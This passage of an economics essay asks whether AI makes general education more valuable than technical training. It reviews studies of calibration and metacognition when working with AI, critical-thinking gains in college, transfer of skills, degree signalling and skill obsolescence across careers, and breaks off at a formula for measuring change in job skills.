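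| Participant | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| High ability, well calibrated | 70.1% | 75.5% |
| High ability, poorly calibrated | 69.8% | 72.4% |
| Low ability, well calibrated | 62.2% | 71.9% |
| Low ability, poorly calibrated | 61.8% | 68.8% |

People with low ability who knew their ability was low gained the most, nearly 10 points. Calibration made almost no difference when people worked alone, but with AI the high-calibration group did about 3 points better than the low-calibration group. Overconfident people lost more by rejecting the AI when it was right, while underconfident people lost more by following it when it was wrong.

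The participants also took a short test of reasoning with visual patterns. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were 1.2 points more accurate without AI, but only about 0.2 points more accurate with it. In this experiment, AI substituted for general reasoning ability and complemented calibration. This is awkward for defenders of general education, who usually present reasoning as its main benefit. But guessing ages from faces takes little reasoning, so the result may not hold for work that takes a lot.

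Of the participants who had AI, 68% would have done better by copying its answers, much as in the hypothetical case with a 95% system. The experiment used an age-recognition model published in 2018, and even fewer people could probably improve on the answers of a stronger one. Caplin and colleagues assigned access to AI at random but could not assign calibration, so well-calibrated people may have gained more for some other reason, such as being more careful.

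*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) tested whether the pattern holds among experts. Martin, who also worked on the photograph experiment, used data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. AI raised their average accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 percentage points more, about as much as the average gain. The estimate is an association and not very robust. It has the same sign in every check but loses statistical significance in several, including one limited to the largest of the three groups of radiologists.

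People may not need a long education to become better calibrated. In an experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised with estimates from an AI that was 94% accurate, then took a test without it. Some participants saw cautious probabilities, while others saw probabilities that matched the AI's high accuracy. Calibration error fell by about a third in the first group but did not fall in the second. Participants practised and took the test on the same kind of image, so the experiment does not show that their better calibration would carry over to other work.

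### Planning and changing approach

Other parts of metacognition, such as planning a task and revising an approach that isn't working, are harder to measure. *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of about a week at a Chinese technology consulting firm in August 2023. The researchers gave ChatGPT accounts to a random half of 250 employees. Supervisors who did not know about the trial then rated the employees' creativity, and two outside raters scored each employee's written suggestions for protecting privacy at work.

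| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity (supervisors) | 3.05 | 4.14 | 1.25 |
| Novelty (outside raters) | 2.78 | 3.11 | 0.35 |
| Usefulness (outside raters) | 2.87 | 3.15 | 0.33 |

In a trial of ChatGPT, Sun and colleagues asked employees how much useful information they had and whether they could switch between tasks or take mental breaks. ChatGPT raised scores by about 1 point on a five-point scale among employees one standard deviation above average in metacognitive strategies. Among those one standard deviation below average, the increase was about 0.3 points and not statistically significant. Employees who reported more of these resources also tended to get higher creativity ratings. These results support a narrower claim than the one in MIT Sloan's press release, *Does generative AI actually enhance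 creativity in the workplace?* (2025), that ChatGPT raised creativity only among employees with strong metacognitive strategies.

Through these resources, ChatGPT added an estimated 0.23 points to supervisors' ratings of employees with strong metacognitive strategies and 0.06 points for those with weak ones. But the resources account for only about a sixth of ChatGPT's total effect on ratings, and Sun and colleagues tested the role of metacognition only in that sixth. Even there, the benefit extended beyond employees with strong strategies, since ChatGPT's effect on the resources was statistically significant for everyone except those at least one standard deviation below average in metacognition, who would normally be a small minority.

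Employees also rated their own metacognitive strategies after the trial, in the same survey that asked about resources. Someone who felt the week with ChatGPT had gone well might have given high ratings on both. Supervisors did not rate employees with strong self-reported strategies as noticeably more creative overall.

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested planning more directly by assigning it at random. They asked 297 knowledge workers to write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, about half the participants used an interface that made them specify their goals and divide the task into steps before the AI wrote a draft. This planning group's briefs scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the control group's. For the second brief, everyone used an ordinary interface,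 and the planning group still scored 0.21 standard deviations higher. They also gave the AI clearer instructions.

Because of the planning, participants spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 in the control group. They also rated the AI as less helpful, even though their work was better. On the second brief, both groups took about 11 minutes. The differences in quality were small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and an AI did most of the scoring. Human raters who scored 107 of the briefs found a larger advantage. The second brief came in the same session, so it is unknown whether the habit lasts.

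This is good evidence that planning helps, but it doesn't obviously favour people with more education. A few extra boxes on a screen were enough to get people to plan, and any employer can add those to its software. Many people evidently need a reminder to plan, since 40% of participants pasted the instructions for the second brief into the AI word for word.

### Whether people check less when they use AI

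The case for judgement also assumes that people will keep using it when an AI answers first. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own abilities reported more. The effort that remained shifted from producing information to checking it and fitting it together.

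The survey relies on people's own accounts of their thinking. It also can't show whether their trust in AI was justified, which matters because checking less can be sensible. If an AI is right in 95% of cases and a worker in 75%, a worker who often overrules the AI will do harm.

Tests that compare confidence with results give more reason for concern. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored about 3 points higher with AI but overestimated their scores by about 4. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* summarises work by Li and colleagues, who found that people's confidence moved towards the AI's average confidence and stayed there. This worsened the calibration of the majority, who were already overconfident. High confidence is justified for a highly accurate AI, but a person who adopts that confidence without the same accuracy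 becomes worse at knowing when to rely on the AI.

So AI may make calibration both more useful and less common. That would normally raise wages for people who have the skill, provided that employers can recognise them.

In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about critical thinking in AI use verified AI statements more often and in more ways. This correlation does not show where they learned the habit, and a laboratory technician may have learned it as easily as a philosophy student.

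The way people work with AI also matters. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had enough time and started a task without AI kept more of their critical thinking, remembered the material better and produced better work. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a research review, describes interfaces designed to slow people down before they accept a recommendation. These reduced over-reliance on AI, but people liked them less.

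Checking also requires the ability to do the work unaided, and experts may lose some of that ability. The same review reports that after doctors began routinely using an AI system to detect adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, the share of their colonoscopies without AI in which they found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. If the AI did cause it, careful reflection alone would not have prevented the misses, because the doctors needed to see the growths.

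### Better performance and higher pay

None of these studies measured wages, and better performance need not bring higher pay. In the invented case, a worker who delegates well gets 5 more cases right in every 100 than one who delegates everything. If each mistake costs the firm $20, that skill is worth $100 per 100 cases. The firm has no reason to pay more than that for it, and will pay much less if most applicants have the same skill. Caplin and colleagues note that some training sessions of less than an hour have improved calibration. If such training works on the job, calibration may be very useful but become too common to earn a large premium.

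If more people were well calibrated, differences in pay could narrow. In the photograph experiment, AI reduced the gap in accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles from 5.8 to 3.9 percentage points. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have shrunk to 2.3 points if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. Employers would then have less reason to pay more for the most able workers. The people who gained most did so largely by deferring to an AI that anyone could use, and they were still less accurate than people with both high ability and good calibration.

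Software may also take over part of the work of deciding when to trust AI. Gans describes how AI providers can estimate the chance of an error on each task and send doubtful cases to a person. Where that works, workers no longer have to make that decision, but they do have to solve the cases that are hardest for the AI. A radiology department with such a system would need people who can read difficult X-rays, so it would reward knowledge of the field more than a general ability to judge when AI is wrong. But a system's stated confidence is not always a good guide. The AI that judged blood cells was right 94% of the time, but its confidence scores were much lower, and the researchers had to adjust them to match its accuracy.

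The studies also don't show which kind of education produces better judgement, because none of them compared people with a general education to people with a technical one. Caplin and colleagues measured calibration on the same task they used to measure the gain from AI, but calibration may not carry over to other tasks. A person may know how far to trust their own reading of an X-ray but not their reading of a contract.

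A demanding general degree could still pay by signalling judgement, which employers cannot easily see in a job applicant. But Gilman expects credentials to depend less on a particular degree and more on a certified record of good decisions. That would reduce the value of a liberal arts degree as a signal, even if the education behind it became more useful. It would also favour people who already have experience, and Gilman worries that AI will remove the junior jobs in which newcomers used to get it.

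## Whether general education teaches transferable thinking

Even if AI raises the pay of people who think critically, general education will benefit only if it teaches critical thinking better than technical training does. Universities often claim that critical thinking is what sets a degree apart from lower-level training, as Pasternak (2025) notes in *Higher education does not teach critical thinking by default*. Decades of tests show that students get better at critical thinking in college, but students in technical subjects seem to improve about as much as the others.

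### How much students gain in college

In *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2015), Huber and Kuncel combined 71 research reports spanning 48 years. The American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2015) reports their estimate that four years of college would move a student from the 50th to the 72nd percentile in critical thinking. On a bell curve, that is a gain of about 0.58 standard deviations. The gains shrank over the period, perhaps because later students arrived with more of these skills, or because colleges admitted more students who were poorly prepared.

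Most studies of critical thinking in college have no comparison group, so some of the gain they measure may come from growing older. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) describes a small study by Pascarella that compared college students with similar people who did not attend. The students ended up 0.44 standard deviations ahead, which suggests that growing older does not explain all of the gain.

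The best-known pessimistic finding comes from *Academically Adrift* (2011), by the sociologists Richard Arum and Josipa Roksa. They measured students' progress with the Collegiate Learning Assessment (CLA), which tests reasoning and writing rather than knowledge of a subject. Of more than 2,300 students at 24 institutions, 45% showed no significant gain in their first two years (UVA Today (2011)). The average gain was 0.18 standard deviations over two years and 0.47 over four (Inside Higher Ed).

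The test's maker, the Council for Aid to Education, reported a larger gain of 0.73 across more than 1,300 colleges. But it compared first-year students with final-year students instead of following the same people. Weaker students are more likely to drop out before the final year, which makes the gain look bigger than it is.

The 45% figure rests on a statistical mistake, as Lane and Oswald show in *Statistically Adrift*. Arum and Roksa judged each student's gain by the margin of error for the whole group's average, which is far smaller than the margin for one person. Suppose students' scores rise by 18 points on average, with a standard deviation of 100 for individual changes. The margin of error is about 4 points for the average of 2,300 students, but about 196 for a single student. If a gain of more than 4 points counts as significant, about 44% of students fail to show one, which is close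 to the published figure. With the correct margin, about 96% would fail, because one person's score is too noisy to reveal an ordinary gain. The 45% figure is therefore very little help in estimating how many students learned something, though the mistake doesn't affect the average gains.

Later results are modest too. An OECD report covers more than 120,000 students in six countries who took CLA+, a newer version of the test. Its final chapter, Van Damme's *Conclusions and prospects*, puts the difference between entering and finishing students at 0.10 standard deviations, although the American scores in the report imply about 0.3. Conversable Economist's *Higher education and critical thinking* (2022) reports that 58% of entering students and 47% of finishing students in the United States scored in the two lowest levels.

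### Technical and general students on the same test

The OECD report also gives American CLA+ scores by field of study, in a chapter by Dawber and Cortellini. The last column below divides each difference by the spread of scores among entering students.

| Field | Entering students | Finishing students | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sciences and engineering | 1,097 | 1,143 | 0.31 |
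| Humanities and languages | 1,069 | 1,110 | 0.28 |
| Business | 1,046 | 1,087 | 0.28 |
| Helping and service fields | 1,018 | 1,078 | 0.44 |

Humanities students scored 23 points higher than business students both when they entered and when they finished. The largest difference between entering and finishing students was in helping and service fields, which mostly prepare people for particular occupations. In the report's international sample, from Chile, Finland, Mexico and the United Kingdom, finishing students scored higher than entering students by 9 points in the humanities and arts, 14 in engineering and related fields, and 22 in health and welfare. These figures compare different people at the start and end of their degrees, so dropout may distort them. Still, they show no sign that the humanities raise scores more than other fields do.

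Huber and Kuncel found no conclusive differences between majors in how much students' thinking skills improved. Arum and Roksa saw the largest gains among mathematics and science students, possibly because those students did more homework (The Wilson Quarterly's *Bad Educations*).

The kind of reasoning that students improve at may depend on their field. When Lehman and Nisbett (1990) followed American undergraduates, social science students improved most at statistical reasoning, while natural science and humanities students improved more at conditional logic, such as working out what follows from an "if" statement. These differences may not show up in a single score for critical thinking.

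But a technical degree does not guarantee gains in critical thinking. Loyalka, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Skill levels and gains in university STEM education*, tested computer science and electrical engineering students in four countries. Unlike the Americans, students in China, India and Russia gained no critical thinking skills over four years. Since the subjects were the same in all four countries, how universities teach and whom they admit probably matter more than whether a course is technical.

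Finland allows a comparison closer to the one between general and vocational education. Its academic universities concentrate on research, while its universities of applied sciences train people for professions. Ursin (2026), in *KAPPAS2 -hanke ja sen keskeiset tulokset*, presents their CLA+ scores:

| | Academic universities | Applied sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Entering students | 1,179 | 1,042 |
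| Finishing students | 1,261 | 1,053 |
| Same students, first test | 1,261 | 1,038 |
| Same students, second test | 1,281 | 1,061 |

The table gives conflicting evidence on whether academic universities teach more critical thinking. The difference in the first two rows is 82 points at academic universities and 11 at the others, which suggests that academic universities teach much more. But in the last two rows, students who took the test twice gained 20 points at academic universities and 23 at the others. Both comparisons are weak because they include few academic university students. The first has just 78 near the end of a first degree, and the second has only 26, so their average gain is very uncertain.

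Most of the gap existed before these students started their degrees. In an earlier round of the Finnish study, Ursin and Hyytinen found that students who had passed the academic school-leaving examination scored 84 points higher than those who had not, and that students with only a vocational qualification scored lowest. Ursin concludes that general upper-secondary schooling seems to strengthen these skills more than vocational schooling does. This is the best support here for general education, but it concerns teenagers' schooling and doesn't separate the effect of the teaching from differences between the pupils who chose each type of school.

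### Teaching critical thinking directly

If schools can teach critical thinking as a separate skill, technical courses can add it without becoming general ones. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023), a meta-analysis of 341 studies by Abrami and colleagues (2015) found that such teaching raised general critical thinking by 0.30 standard deviations. A typical student who received it would outscore about 62% of those who did not. The gain was larger, at 0.57, on tests of critical thinking within the subject students were learning. Gains were about as large in science and technology as in other subjects.

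The teaching worked best when it combined realistic problems, discussion and mentoring. An apprenticeship could offer all three, while a large humanities lecture course might offer none. In *Redesigning a General Education Science Course to Promote Critical Thinking*, students improved in a course about how science reaches its conclusions, but not in a traditional general education course that focused on facts.

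The gains may not last. Huber and Kuncel found that adding critical thinking instruction to a degree did not produce larger gains in the long run. Nursing programmes put special emphasis on critical thinking, yet nursing students gained no more than others. Students in ordinary courses may catch up, or a special course may mainly prepare people for the test that follows it.

The quality of the research is another problem. Schoute and Alexander's *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education* reviewed 45 studies published between 2010 and 2023. Results were positive in 11 of 17 cases when researchers tested students' thinking, and in 24 of 30 when they asked students about their own abilities or attitudes. The self-reported results deserve less weight because students are poor judges of their own thinking.

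Teaching metacognition has a better record of lasting effects. De Boer and colleagues (2018) combined 48 trials of lessons in planning, monitoring and checking one's own work. The lessons raised academic performance by 0.50 standard deviations at first and by 0.63 at a later follow-up. If metacognition helps people use AI, as some of the workplace experiments suggest, these lessons may be worth adding to any course. But the trials measured only schoolwork, so they don't show whether people keep the habit when they start a job.

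### Why thinking skills transfer poorly

Transfer means applying something learned in one setting to a different one. General education depends on it more than technical training does, because its students practise on poems or historical documents and later work on budgets and contracts.

Gick and Holyoak (1980) showed how easily transfer fails. They asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people found it unaided. Others first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army and sending small groups along several roads. About 30% of them solved the tumour problem. Once the researchers told them that the story might help, about 75% did, so many people had understood the principle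 without noticing that it applied.

Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist, argued in *Critical Thinking* (2007) that critical thinking is hard to teach because people notice a problem's surface, such as whether it involves tumours or armies, before its structure. They see the structure much more easily in a field they know well. Advice such as "look at the issue from several sides" does little for someone who doesn't know what the sides are. On this view, studying a field such as accounting or engineering in depth is a good way to learn critical thinking, but mainly within that field.

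A study by Tiruneh and colleagues (2016) supports Willingham. They redesigned a university course on electricity and magnetism to encourage critical thinking. Students in the redesigned course outperformed a comparison group on a test of critical thinking about physics, but not on a general critical thinking test. Lane and Oswald make the same point when they tease Arum and Roksa for being highly capable critical thinkers in many contexts, but perhaps not in significance testing.

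Willingham's argument also implies a limit to technical training. If good thinking is tied to a field, an engineer who has to change occupation won't be able to use much of it in the new one. A broad education at least gives people some knowledge in several fields, though perhaps too little to think well in any of them.

AI could make it easier to apply knowledge from one field to another. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, most people could apply a principle to a new problem once someone pointed out the connection, and a chatbot can readily suggest such connections. That would help people with a broad education use what they know, but it would also make spotting connections a less scarce ability. I know of no wage study that separates the two effects.

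### Degrees as signals

In *The Case Against Education* (2018), the economist Bryan Caplan uses students' failure to transfer what they learn to attack the idea that employers pay for what colleges teach. Students spend years on subjects they will never use at work and soon forget, yet employers pay graduates much more. He concludes that a degree mostly signals intelligence, diligence and willingness to conform, and that signalling accounts for about 80% of the return to education. One of his main pieces of evidence is that the final year of a degree raises pay far more than earlier years, though students presumably don't learn far more in that year. Caplan wants more vocational education because it teaches skills that people use.

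The jump in pay at graduation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who drop out just before the end differ from those who finish, and employers may be paying for that difference. The exit-exam comparison described earlier largely avoids this problem, and it shows little increase in pay from the diploma itself.

Schooling also seems to improve thinking in general. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined studies of more than 600,000 people, including studies of laws that forced some pupils to stay in school longer. They found that an extra year of education raised intelligence test scores by about 1 to 5 points. Caplan's supporters can answer that higher test scores need not mean better work.

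Aryal, Bhuller and Lange (2022) estimated the share of signalling more directly, using Norwegian laws that lengthened compulsory schooling. Their method relies on the idea that a firm may at first treat a young worker's extra year of school as a sign of ability, but after years of watching that person work, it pays for actual productivity. They estimated the return to the individual at 7.9% per year of school, and attributed 70% of it to higher productivity and 30% to signalling, a far smaller signalling share than Caplan's.

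These studies are mostly about keeping teenagers in school, so they can't show how much of the return to a philosophy degree comes from signalling. That share could well be larger than for a nursing or engineering degree, where employers use more of what the course taught. A signal raises a graduate's pay as much as a skill does, as long as employers keep believing it.

### What AI does to signals

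A signal works only if it costs less for able people than for others. In the model that Michael Spence published in 1973, a degree separates the two groups when:

cost to able people < extra pay < cost to less able people

Suppose a degree brings $50,000 in extra lifetime pay and costs an able student $30,000 in effort and fees, but a less able student $70,000. Only the able student enrols, so employers can infer ability from the degree. If AI writes the essays and the less able student's cost drops to $40,000, both enrol, and employers can no longer use the degree to tell them apart. Supervised exams and practical assessments would keep that student's cost high, so the danger is greatest for degrees that rely on written coursework, as many in the humanities do.

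AI has already weakened the written job application as a signal to employers. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work. Employers were willing to pay more for workers whose applications closely addressed the job before language models arrived, but not afterwards. In a simulation where written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

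Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online work platform that introduced a tool for writing cover letters. The link between a well-matched letter and an employer's reply weakened by 51%, and employers gave more weight to applicants' work histories.

Freelance work is an unusual market because most applicants have a public record of past jobs, which new graduates lack. Employers who stop trusting cover letters could rely more on degrees, which would help graduates of selective colleges whatever they studied. They could also ask for evidence of work, which would favour people who have finished an apprenticeship, or test applicants themselves. Van Damme writes that global employers already test applicants more often because they no longer trust degrees to guarantee skills such as critical thinking. Reliable tests would help a good thinker from a vocational school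 at least as much as one with a liberal arts degree.

### What employers ask for and what they pay for

Employers regularly say they want general skills. In the *Job Outlook 2025* survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, nearly 90% of employers looked for evidence of problem-solving on graduates' CVs. Smagorinsky (2026), in *Surprise! Employers are looking for skills taught in liberal arts courses*, cites a 2026 Cornell University report that found employers unhappy with how recent graduates work in groups, handle uncertainty and respond to feedback.

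Smagorinsky, a retired education professor, takes this as support for the liberal arts over technical and vocational education, but the evidence he describes doesn't compare the two. The Cornell report recommends group projects, internships and periods of paid work during a degree, which are standard in much vocational education. And the complaints are about recent university graduates.

Job advertisements and pay are better evidence than surveys, because an employer can say it values a skill without having to hire or pay for it. Deming and Kahn (2018) found that pay within the same occupation tended to be higher in American firms and cities where advertisements for professionals asked more often for cognitive and social skills. This suggests that employers mean some of what they say in surveys. But firms that pay well can also be more selective, and many of those advertisements probably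 asked for a particular technical degree as well.

American engineering graduates earn considerably more than humanities graduates, although science and engineering students' scores on CLA+, a test of critical thinking and writing, rise by about as much during college as humanities students' scores. Higher scores at entry may explain part of the difference in pay. Employers are probably paying for knowledge of engineering in much of the rest.

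## How fast skills lose value over a career

Employers pay engineering graduates partly for knowledge, some of which will go out of date before they retire. Economists call this skill obsolescence. If technical knowledge becomes obsolete faster than general knowledge, technical training could pay more at 25 and less at 50. General education would have a further advantage if it made new skills easier to learn. In several European countries, men with vocational education fall behind late in their careers, but the best American data show no such decline for engineers and computer scientists.

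### Why education may pay more when technology changes faster

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, ranked jobs by how much they require people to adapt. They put routine work, such as running a power saw or diagnosing a fault in a car, at the bottom, and work that requires keeping up with improving technology at the top. They argued that education matters most in the jobs at the top, because educated people adopt new methods sooner.

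Nelson and Phelps drew their evidence from American farming, where better-educated farmers adopted profitable innovations earlier. These farmers understood farm journals and government advice better, so they could better tell promising ideas from poor ones. A farmer with less schooling was prudent to wait until a neighbour had succeeded. Nelson and Phelps conceded that family background might explain part of the pattern, since prosperous and progressive families could also afford more schooling.

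Their simplest model is:

A(t) = T(t − w(h))

The technology in use (A) lags behind the best available (T) by a delay (w) that shrinks as education (h) rises. Suppose that better-educated managers adopt new methods two years sooner. Their firms are about 2% more productive than others if available technology improves by 1% a year, and about 8% more productive if it improves by 4% a year. If technology stands still, there is nothing new to adopt and education brings no gain.

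In a second model, firms close a share φ of the gap between their own technology and the best available each year, and φ rises with education. If the best technology improves at a rate λ, the gap settles at λ/φ of the firm's own level. At 2% improvement a year, the best technology ends up 20% ahead of firms that close a tenth of the gap each year and 10% ahead of firms that close a fifth. At 4%, the gaps are 40% and 20%. Closing a fifth of the gap each year instead of a tenth therefore raises a firm's technology level by about 9% at the slower rate of improvement and about 17% at the faster one.

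Schultz (1974), in *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria*, applied similar reasoning to economic change in general. Growth and modernisation keep disrupting people's arrangements, and schooling helps them decide how to respond. For example, a typist whose office buys word processors has to decide whether to retrain, change employer or wait.

AI may speed up technological change, which would make adaptable people more valuable. But it may also help less educated people adapt, because a farmer who struggles with a technical journal can ask a chatbot to explain it. If technology improved by 4% a year instead of 2%, but educated managers were only one year ahead instead of two, their advantage would stay at about 4%.

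### Two kinds of education in one model

Nelson and Phelps did not separate general from technical education, and their examples of people who keep up with technology include scientists in large firms. Krueger and Kumar (2003) made the distinction in *Skill-specific rather then General Education*. In their model, general education costs more but enables people to operate new technologies. A country that favours vocational education grows more slowly than one that favours general education, and the gap widens as new technologies arrive faster. They suggest that Europe's vocational systems may have worked well in the 1960s and 1970s but held back growth in the 1980s and 1990s.

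A companion paper, *US-Europe Differences in Technology-Driven Growth* (2003), quantifies the idea. Manufacturing output per worker in the United States grew by 2.3% a year from 1986 to 1990 and by 4.3% a year in the 1990s, while growth in the European Union rose only from 3.0% to 3.1%. Krueger and Kumar estimated that the United States subsidised general education about two and a half times as heavily as vocational education, while Germany and Italy subsidised the two about equally. In their calculations, this difference in subsidies explains more of the growth gap than Europe's costs of dismissing workers or its regulation of firms.

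The result depends heavily on the companion paper's assumption that vocational education is useful only to firms that stick to established methods, and so can't help anyone adopt a new technology. German metalworking apprentices who learned to run computer-controlled machine tools are a clear counterexample.

Italy is also an awkward case. Krueger and Kumar chose it, along with Germany, as a system very different from the American one. But in the survey that Hanushek and colleagues used, 72% of Italian men whose education ended at secondary level had taken a general programme, compared with 15% in Germany. Official statistics give Italy a larger vocational share than the survey does. Italian productivity growth nevertheless slowed in the 1990s while Germany's sped up, although reunification distorts the comparison.

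### Two careers that cross

An invented example shows what faster obsolescence could do to pay. A technical graduate starts on $50,000 and gets raises of 1% a year, while a general graduate starts on $44,000 and gets 2.5%. The general graduate catches up after t years, when:

44,000 × 1.025ᵗ = 50,000 × 1.01ᵗ

This gives t = ln(50/44) ÷ ln(1.025/1.01), or about 9 years. If AI made the technical graduate's skills obsolete so quickly that their pay stopped growing, the general graduate would catch up after about 5 years.

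General graduates whose pay catches up with that of technical graduates may still earn less over a lifetime, because the technical graduates' advantage comes first. Money earned early can pay off debts or earn interest, so economists discount later pay. At a discount rate of 3%, $103 next year is worth $100 today. The table shows total discounted pay over 40 years, in thousands of dollars. The last column assumes that general education takes three more years, all unpaid.

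| Discount rate | Technical | General, same start | General, three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,444 | 2,966 | 2,628 |
| 3% | 1,400 | 1,603 | 1,367 |
| 8% | 719 | 757 | 587 |
| 13% | 466 | 464 | 319 |

If both graduates start work at the same time, the technical one comes out ahead only at discount rates above about 12.6%, which is higher than most people would use. If the general graduate starts three years later, the technical one comes out ahead at any rate above about 2.3%. In this example, the length of the course matters at least as much as how fast pay grows.

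The calculation also assumes that the difference in raises lasts for 40 years. If the general graduate's raises dropped to 1% after 15 years, that graduate's lead at a 3% discount rate would shrink from about 15% to about 4%, even with no delay. Knowing whether and when earnings cross in real careers requires evidence about pay and employment at different ages.

### Men with general and vocational education in eleven countries

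The best-known evidence that vocational education loses its advantage comes from Hanushek and colleagues. They used the International Adult Literacy Survey, which tested and interviewed adults between 1994 and 1998. Their main sample was men aged 16 to 65 who had finished at least secondary school in eleven countries with large vocational systems: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovenia and Switzerland.

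They expected selection to distort any simple comparison, because students with better test scores and more educated parents tend to choose general programmes. So they looked at how the gap in employment changes with age. If selection affects older and younger men equally, it can explain why a gap exists but not why the gap changes. In their simplest estimate, the general group's employment advantage at age a, in percentage points, is:

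−6.9 + 2.1 × (a − 16)/10

At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with vocational training. The gap closed at 49, and by 65 the men with a general education were about 3 points more likely to have one. When Hanushek and colleagues adjusted for literacy scores, the gap closed at 54, and their preferred estimate implies about 59. The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than the age at which the two groups are equally likely to have a job.

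The pattern was strongest in Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, where many vocational students train as apprentices. It did not appear in the United States, Chile, Italy or New Zealand, the four countries with little vocational education. People there may not know whether their courses counted as general or vocational, which would make the comparison less reliable.

Workers with general education overtake those with vocational education much earlier in pay than in employment. In a 2006 German survey, the vocational group earned more until around age 30. The general group then earned more, and its lead stopped growing at around 50. Obsolescence may affect wages first because men may accept a worse-paid job long before they stop working.

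Vocationally trained men in Germany were still more likely to have a job when young and less likely when old after Hanushek and colleagues left out occupations where most workers often stand. This tested whether the pattern arises because vocational jobs wear people out, and it was possible because the survey recorded the last occupation of men who no longer worked. Men with a general education were 13.6 percentage points less likely than vocationally trained men to have a job at 16 and 11.5 points more likely at 65, with the two groups equally likely at 43.

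They also looked at Austrian men who lost their jobs when their workplaces closed, because these men did not choose when to leave. They matched 3,417 of them to similar men whose workplaces stayed open, and followed both groups for up to ten years. After a closure, employment fell less for blue-collar workers than for white-collar workers among men under 50, but more among men over 50.

This makes early retirement by choice a less likely explanation, but the evidence is weaker than it appears. The Austrian records contain no information on education, so Hanushek and colleagues used blue-collar work as a stand-in for vocational training, but by their strictest definition, only 13% of white-collar workers had a general education. They measured the loss relative to similar workers who had kept their workplaces, and when they measured it in percentage points instead, the oldest blue-collar and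 white-collar workers did equally well.

Differences in later training may explain some of the divergence. In the survey, which covered the eleven countries and others, 37% of men with a general education had taken job-related courses in the previous year, compared with 30% of men with a vocational education. This gap widened with age in the apprenticeship countries. Hanushek and colleagues could not tell whether general education makes people more adaptable or just makes further courses cheaper or easier for them.

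They then compared lifetime earnings in the three apprenticeship countries, discounting later pay at 3%.

| Country | Education with higher lifetime earnings | Discount rate at which the two tie | Growth in GDP per person, 1970–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | General, by 24% | 9.6% | 2.2% a year |
| Denmark | General, by 6% | 5.4% | 2.1% a year |
| Switzerland | Vocational, by 8% | 1.0% | 1.1% a year |

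Hanushek and colleagues suggest that general education pays off more in Germany and Denmark because their economies grew and changed faster. This fits Nelson and Phelps's theory, but three countries are very few to test it on. Germany and Denmark grew at almost the same rate, yet the advantage of general education was four times as large in Germany. The totals also depend on the employment gap at the start of a career, and the method doesn't remove selection bias from that gap.

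### What happens to students who could have gone either way

The survey compares everyone who took one kind of education with everyone who took the other. A student choosing between them needs to know how similar people fare on each route, and several Nordic studies come closer to measuring that.

In *Labor Market Returns to Vocational Secondary Education* (2022), Silliman and Virtanen used Finland's centralised admissions system to compare applicants who narrowly got into the vocational track with those who narrowly missed it. Admission raised annual income by about 7% at age 31, with no sign that the gain was shrinking. Admission also did not make people more likely to work in jobs at risk from automation. The income gain was larger for applicants who preferred vocational education, which suggests that neither track is best for everyone.

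Norway's 1994 reform of its vocational track added more general subjects, improved access to apprenticeships and created a route to college. Bertrand, Mogstad and Mountjoy compared students born just before and just after the cut-off in *Improving Educational Pathways to Social Mobility* (2021). After the reform, more disadvantaged men completed a vocational education instead of dropping out, and they earned more as adults. The reform changed several things at once, so some of the gain may have come from the added general subjects.

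Adding general subjects does not always help, though. Sweden tested vocational programmes that were a year longer and more academic. In *Does more general education reduce the risk of future unemployment?* (2013), Hall found no evidence that these programmes protected people from unemployment in the recession of 2008 to 2010. Among students with low school grades, those in the longer programmes were more likely to become unemployed, probably because more of them had dropped out.

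These studies deal with selection better than the international survey does, but they mostly follow people only into their thirties, so they do not rule out a loss of employment after 50. They do conflict with the German finding that the pay advantage shifts from vocational to general education at around 30. Finland also teaches most of its vocational students in schools, while the late-career decline was strongest in countries that rely on apprenticeships. The Nordic results are probably more relevant for a teenager who dislikes academic work, since a general education can't make students more adaptable if they never finish it.

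### How quickly employers change the skills they ask for

The dispute over technical degrees concerns different people. Hanushek and colleagues mostly counted university degrees as general, while Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared American graduates by subject. They first measured how quickly skills go out of date, using online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. For each occupation, they calculated:

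skill change = Σ |share of ads asking for the skill in 2019 − share in 2007|

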